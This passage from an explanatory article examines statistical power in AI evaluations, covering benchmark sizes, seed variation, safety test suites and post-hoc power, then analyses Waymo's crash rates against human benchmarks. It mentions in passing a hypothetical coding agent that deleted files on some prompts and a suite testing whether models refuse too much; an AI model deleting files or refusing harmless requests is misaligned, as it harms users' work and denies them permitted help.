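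Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, recommend publishing the minimum detectable effect before running such a test. With 500 items and an assumed d of 10%, the minimum is about 4 percentage points. They compressed four models and tested each on four benchmarks, and the largest of the 16 changes in accuracy was 3.2 points, below that minimum. If d were 5%, the minimum would be 2.8 points and the 3.2-point change would exceed it. They couldn't check which value of d was right because they hadn't kept the item-by-item results.

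### Differences between training runs

More test items alone can't show that one training method is better than another, because each trained model is a single draw from the many its method could produce. All the trials on one model form a cluster, so running more trials on it doesn't show how much another model trained the same way would differ.

This variation can be very large. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), a study of agents trained by reinforcement learning, repeated one training update with five random seeds, and the success rate ranged from 0 to 86%. An earlier draft had relied on a single run that scored 0 out of 14, and the repeated runs did not support its most distinctive claim. The researchers estimated that with this much variation, and gains of the size that other papers report, a single-run comparison would get the direction of the difference wrong almost half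 the time.

*The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) measured the same kind of variation for methods that automatically revise an agent's harness, the software around its model. In nine papers on such methods, the median reported gap was 3.4 percentage points. Detecting a gap of that size with 80% power takes 5 to 23 independent runs of each method, depending on the benchmark. Detecting a gap of 1.2 points, the lower quartile, takes 33 to 181 runs. If the published gaps are exaggerated, as significant results from small tests tend to be, detecting the true gaps takes more runs.

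Even a small random choice can change which method scores better in a comparison. Singh compared GPTQ and AWQ, two compression methods that are calibrated on a sample of text. Across five samples, the better method changed in 5 of 8 combinations of model and benchmark. Averaging over the five samples made the ranking much more stable, but it remained uncertain in two combinations.

### Safety tests

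Kaur calculated the power of eight widely used safety test suites to detect that a new model fails half as often as an old one. She assumed that the old model fails on 1% of prompts in every suite, so the results depend only on the number of prompts. At a one-sided 5% level, power ranged from 15% for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59% for SafetyBench, with 2,100; it was 23% for AdvBench and 19% for HarmBench. Reaching 80% would take about 3,700 prompts per model. If the old model failed on 8% of prompts instead, half of the suites would have enough power.

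The range includes suites that measure different things. XSTest uses 250 harmless prompts to check whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. AdvBench and HarmBench are more typical of tests designed to provoke harmful answers.

Even these figures are too optimistic for the smallest suites. With 250 prompts, the expected counts are 2.5 and 1.25 failures, too few for a normal approximation. The exact test for two counts has only about 4% power.

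Running both models on the same prompts could increase power for the larger suites, but Kaur's calculation doesn't account for this because it treats the two sets of results as independent. In the best case, the new model fixes half of the old one's failures and adds none. McNemar's exact test would then have about 98% power with 2,100 prompts. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, it would have only 12% power, because a significant result requires at least five fixed failures and there would be 2.6 on average.

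Seven of the eight suites are still large enough that a run with no failures would put the upper bound on one model's failure rate below 1%.

### How often papers report uncertainty

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Twenty-nine experts read the papers and recorded how each benchmark worked. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

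Between 46% and 67% of the newer papers that Anand examined reported some measure of uncertainty. This doesn't necessarily mean practice has improved, because those papers compare systems, while the 445 mostly present new tests. About 70% of the newer papers reported the number of test items, but only about 20% reported whether the researchers ran the evaluation more than once. Without that information, readers can't tell how much the score would vary from run to run.

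Developers' safety reports give even less detail. The nine that Kaur reviewed rarely gave exact counts, and none reported how strongly repeated results were correlated. Mathematical difficulty is probably not the main reason for these omissions, since statistical software for the calculations is free and easy to use. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a review presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, also concluded that the tools exist but adoption is uneven.

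### Calculating power after a test

Researchers disagree about whether to calculate power once the results are known. *NLPStatTest* (Zhu, Mak and colleagues, 2020) offers software that does so by resampling the observed results. Card and colleagues advise against calculating power from the effect observed in a single experiment, citing a long-standing objection among statisticians.

The objection to calculating power from the observed effect is that the result only restates the p-value. If the observed effect is z standard errors from zero, power for a true effect of that size is about Φ(|z| − 1.96), where Φ is the normal distribution function. A p-value of 0.20 always gives 25% power, 0.05 gives 50% and 0.005 gives 80%. Every non-significant result therefore appears underpowered, even one from a very large test of two identical models.

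Kotawala acknowledges that, for a single pair, the leaderboard measure contains no more information than the p-value, but defends it as a guide to benchmark design because it estimates how many questions a future test would need to detect a gap of the displayed size. This is reasonable as long as the displayed gap is close to the true one, but the smallest gaps are also the least certain. The measure can also count a pair as unresolved when the test was well designed. If a test has exactly 80% power for the true gap, this will happen half the time, because the observed gap will be below 2.80 standard errors.

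The objection doesn't apply when the effect size comes from outside the test. Kaur chose a halving as the effect size in advance, and Card and colleagues predicted each gain from other papers' results. Zhu and colleagues' software can also use an effect size from earlier studies.

*The Dice Roll Method* (2026) used assumed effect sizes to calculate the power of studies of language models' brand recommendations. Studies that repeated each query five times had only 15% to 19% power to detect a conventionally large effect in a single comparison. One study with ten repetitions had 43% to 63% power. These calculations reflect the studies' designs because they don't depend on the studies' results.

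### When the benchmark is the whole population

Some researchers argue that power is irrelevant when a test covers every case of interest. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) makes this argument about language models that select papers for a systematic review. If a model has classified every abstract for the review and the correct answers are known, its error rate on that review has no sampling error. Kotawala agrees that a gap on a fixed set of questions needs no statistical test if only those questions matter.

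The argument is correct, but it applies only to claims about those items. *LLM4SCREENLIT* itself recommends confidence intervals for deciding whether one model is generally better than another, or for measuring how inconsistent a model is. If a developer has 40 prompts that once made a coding agent delete files, and a new version passes all 40, the developer can report that as a fact. But the result doesn't give the deletion rate on other prompts, and it could change on the next run if the agent's answers vary.

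The same data can support very different conclusions depending on the population they are used to describe. *Aggregate Disambiguation Systems* (2026) tested whether a panel of seven evaluators was enough to give a stable verdict on each of 50 cases. It was enough in 47 cases when panels were drawn only from the study's 40 evaluators. When the researchers treated those 40 as a sample from a wider population, they couldn't guarantee a stable verdict in any case.

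Like Miller, Bean and colleagues regard benchmark items as a sample from a much larger set, which supports using confidence intervals. But the usual formulas assume a random sample, and only 17% of the benchmarks in their review used random sampling for any of their items, while 12% relied entirely on data that was easy to obtain. The intervals are therefore often too narrow to reflect the real uncertainty about other items.

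### Whether underpowered claims are wrong

A claim can be true even if the test behind it was too small. In the audit, Singh calls no claim of equivalence false and stresses that several are very probably correct. *The Dice Roll Method* likewise states that its power calculations don't test the published findings.

Low power makes a significant result less convincing. Suppose that 10% of the changes researchers try are real improvements, and that a useless change has a 2.5% chance of appearing significantly better. Then 78% of the significant improvements are real if the studies have 80% power, but only 47% are if they have 20% power. If half of the changes were real improvements, the figures would be 97% and 89%, so low power matters much less when the claims were plausible to begin with.

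Several small tests can be informative together. Suppose five teams each ran the deadline test with 5,000 trials per arm, which gives 24% power to detect a doubling. If the rate really had doubled, there would be a 25% chance that none of them found a significant effect, but combining their counts would give 25,000 trials per arm and about 80% power. Similarly, if one model scores higher than another on all eight separate benchmarks, the two-sided p-value is 2/2⁸, or 0.8%, even if none of the eight gaps is significant. Card and colleagues suggested studying claims across several tasks in this way but left it for future work.

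Combining results works only if researchers publish all of them. If the five teams reported only significant results, the combined estimate would be too high, and if they gave percentages without counts, nobody could combine the results properly. Researchers would also have to choose the eight benchmarks before anyone saw the scores.

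## Crash rates of driverless cars

Unlike most AI developers, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes how often its system failed, how much people used it, and the data needed to repeat the comparison. Its cars have now driven far enough without a human driver that calculations about rare failures can be tested on a real product.

Driving does not divide naturally into trials, so analysts count crashes per mile. For k crashes in M miles, the estimated rate is k/M, and the Poisson bounds and intervals apply with M in place of the number of trials n.

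### The forecast

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the RAND Corporation, calculates how many miles a test fleet would need to drive, using the 2013 US rates for human drivers as benchmarks.

| Aim (95% confidence) | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound the rate at the human level, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
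| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a 20% improvement with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The first row is the rule of three, and the second is the 96 failures that a ±20% margin requires. The third takes a little more work. Let H be the human death rate and λ the car's true rate. In n miles, the expected shortfall in deaths is (H − λ)n, and the standard deviation of the car's count is √(λn). For a one-sided 5% test with 80% power, the shortfall has to be 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487 standard deviations, so

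n = λ × [2.487/(H − λ)]²

With H at 1.09 and λ at 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles, this gives 11.3 billion miles. Over that distance, driverless cars would have about 99 deaths and human drivers 124. Kalra and Paddock also give a figure of 5 billion miles, which leaves out the 0.842 term and so has only 50% power. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles.

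They concluded that developers could not show safety by test-driving alone. Automotive Fleet's *New testing methods urged for self driving cars* quotes Paddock as saying that even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions about safety. That is true of conclusions about deaths, and about small improvements in the rate of anything else. But detecting an 80% reduction in crashes takes only about a twentieth of the miles needed to detect a 20% reduction. If human drivers would have had 6.3 crashes over some distance, two or fewer is significantly better at the same one-sided level, and a car with an 80% lower crash rate would achieve that 87% of the time.

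| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles to show an 80% reduction | Miles to show a 20% reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 | 1.7 million | 33 million |
| Crash with an airbag deployment | 1.61 | 3.9 million | 77 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 30 million | 590 million |
| Death | 0.0109 | 580 million | 11.3 billion |

The first three rates are Waymo's latest benchmarks for the cities it serves, and the last is the national rate from 2013. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), which analyzed 6.1 million miles driven with trained operators on board, also stated that large differences take fewer miles to detect.

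*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that Kalra and Paddock treat a car as if its mileage were all anyone knew about it. Developers take many precautions before a car drives alone, so the post argues for asking how much the miles add to the confidence those precautions justify. It concedes that strong claims are still hard to prove.

### Waymo's results as the miles grew

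In *Safety performance of the Waymo rider-only automated driving system*, Victor, Kusano and colleagues found no reported injuries in the first million driverless miles. That gives an upper bound of 3.0 injury crashes per million miles, which is above the human benchmark of 2.80 that Waymo used in its next comparison. A million miles was therefore too few to show that the cars had a lower injury crash rate than human drivers.

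Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023) made that comparison in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks*. They all worked for Waymo, but they took the crashes from federally required reports and listed every one. Over 7.14 million miles, the cars had 4 crashes with a reported injury, where human drivers would have had 20. The difference was large enough to be statistically significant with only four crashes.

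| Miles driven | Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.14 million (to October 2023) | Police-reported | 15 | 33 | 0.45 (0.25–0.74) |
| | Any injury | 4 | 20 | 0.20 (0.05–0.51) |
| 44 million (to December 2024, two cities) | Airbag | 13 | 78 | 0.17 (0.09–0.29) |
| 271.3 million (to June 2026) | Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.18 (0.15–0.21) |
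| | Airbag | 80 | 437 | 0.18 (0.15–0.23) |
| | Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.05 (0.01–0.15) |

The counts for 44 million miles come from Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*. The counts for 271.3 million miles are calculated from the percentages and differences on Waymo's safety data page. The intervals are exact Poisson limits that treat the human rate as known.

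Kusano and colleagues printed wider intervals, such as 0.04–0.56 for injuries. The code in their appendix halves the 5% error risk twice, so their "95%" intervals are 97.5% intervals. Correcting this makes two more of their results statistically significant. In Phoenix, the ratio for injury crashes was 0.31, and its interval narrows from 0.05–1.01 to 0.06–0.91, which makes the reduction significant. In San Francisco, the ratio for crashes of any severity was 1.57, and its interval narrows from 0.99–2.37 to 1.05–2.26, which makes the increase significant.

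A single crash can change an estimate that is based on only four. Waymo (2023) first announced an 85% reduction in injury crashes, which is what three crashes against 20 would give. The final paper, which covered the same miles, reported an 80% reduction based on four crashes. Kusano and colleagues counted the fourth because the written account mentioned someone going to hospital, although its severity was recorded as "unknown".

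The results for serious injuries came much later. At the current benchmark of 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, a fleet with no such crashes would need about 18 million miles to show a significant difference at the two-sided 5% level. Waymo reported 92% fewer of these crashes than the benchmark at 170 million miles, Waymo (2026) reported 94% fewer at 220 million, and the figure at 271 million is 95%. All three percentages are consistent with a total that stayed at three crashes as the miles grew. The rise is weak evidence that the cars were improving, because a fleet with a constant rate of 3 crashes per 170 million miles would have about a 17% chance of driving another 100 million miles without one.

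An overall ratio also averages over very different kinds of crash. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had been in 15 injury crashes with another vehicle at an intersection, against 404 expected, a reduction of 96%. For front-to-rear collisions, the count was 88 against 169 expected, a reduction of 48%. For head-on crashes that deployed an airbag, it was 9 against 13 expected, too few to tell whether the rates differ.

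### Deaths

Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles to test fatal crashes separately. Its page includes them in the "serious injury or worse" category.

At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. A record without a single death over that distance would give an upper bound of 1.10 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human rate of 1.09. One death would raise the distance needed for that bound from 275 million miles to 435 million. (This is only a rough comparison. The national rate counts people killed on all kinds of road, while Waymo's rates count vehicles in crashes on city streets. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment*, provide local rates for the 50 largest US urban areas.)

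The fleet was adding about 50 million miles a quarter in the first half of 2026. At that pace, it would reach 580 million miles around the end of 2027, enough to show an 80% reduction in deaths. Showing a 20% reduction would take more than 50 years.

### Pooling miles across software versions

Waymo changed its software, vehicles and service areas while it collected these miles, so its published crash rates are averages over many versions of the system. Kusano and colleagues list this as a limitation. Waymo defends combining the miles by arguing that splitting them reduces statistical power and that recent miles make up a growing share of the total. It also says that studies of earlier safety technology, such as automatic emergency braking, group different versions and manufacturers.

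Pooling all the miles is reasonable for estimating how many crashes the service has prevented so far. But someone deciding whether to ride tomorrow wants the rate for the current version, which the pooled figure could badly misstate. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, so 37% of the total came from the following six months. If the injury crash rate had risen by half in the latest quarter, the pooled reduction would have fallen only from 82% to 80%.

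Analysts can isolate a single quarter by subtracting one data release from the next. With about 50 million miles and 34 injury crashes, a quarterly rate has a margin of error of about ±34%. If the old rate is known, detecting that an update has doubled it takes enough miles to expect about 10 crashes at the old rate. For injury crashes, that is about 15 million miles, or less than four weeks of driving. For serious-injury crashes, which have occurred about once per 90 million miles, it is roughly 900 million miles. Waymo would have replaced the software many times by then, so the evidence that a new version is safe has to come mostly from simulation, closed-course tests and the frequency of milder crashes.

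Developers of language models have the same problem. Each new model starts with no exposure, and a long record from its predecessor helps estimate its failure rate only to the extent that the two models behave alike.

### The human benchmark

Random error in the human crash rate adds little uncertainty to the ratio between Waymo's rate and the human rate. In an example on Waymo's page with 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, the interval for the ratio barely changes once the human drivers have covered more than 100 million miles, and they have covered billions. The larger uncertainty is whether the human figures count the same things as Waymo's, and more miles do not reduce it.

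Comparisons of minor crash rates depend heavily on which crashes are counted. Waymo has to report any contact that causes damage, while people often don't report a dented bumper. In San Francisco, Kusano and colleagues compared Waymo with two human benchmarks. One added an estimate of unreported crashes to police reports and gave a rate of 10.5 crashes per million miles. The other used sensors in ride-hailing cars and gave 64.9, partly because it included events such as hitting a curb without damage. Waymo's crash rate was 1.57 times the human rate by the first benchmark and 0.30 times by the second. Kusano and colleagues called these results inconclusive.

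Mismatched definitions can also reverse a result. According to their paper, Cummings (2024) found that Waymo's crash rate was four times the human rate by comparing all of Waymo's reported crashes with only the human crashes reported to police. Another common mistake is to divide the number of human crashes, instead of the number of crashed vehicles, by miles driven. The average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so this makes human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

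Injury crashes are easier to compare, but they still need a correction for underreporting. Waymo assumes in its benchmark that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported, an estimate from national data that may not fit each city. Without the correction, the estimated reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to about 74%. That change is larger than the plausible sampling error, since the sampling interval runs from 79% to 85%. Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark with or without the correction.

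The human benchmark also changes as the service grows. The reduction in injury crashes was 80% at 7 million miles and 82% at 271 million, although Waymo's rate rose from 0.56 to 0.67 per million miles and the human benchmark rose from 2.80 to 3.77. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles on the San Francisco streets that Waymo uses and 1.95 on those in Phoenix, so the average human rate depends on where the cars drive. Waymo now weights the human rate by the areas in which its cars drive, but it lacks the data to adjust for the time of day.

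Other comparisons reach similar conclusions. Waymo's page describes a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which found 92% fewer claims for bodily injury than for human drivers in general and 90% fewer than for those in recent cars. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports an independent analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's rate was higher than the human rate in only one of the four cities, Austin, but that rate is probably based on very few miles, since Waymo's operation there was still small at the end of 2024.

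These comparisons all require the distance the cars drove, which the federal crash reports do not include. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, so it covers every company that files those reports. This method can show that relatively few of one company's crashes happen at intersections, but not whether its cars crash less often than human drivers do.
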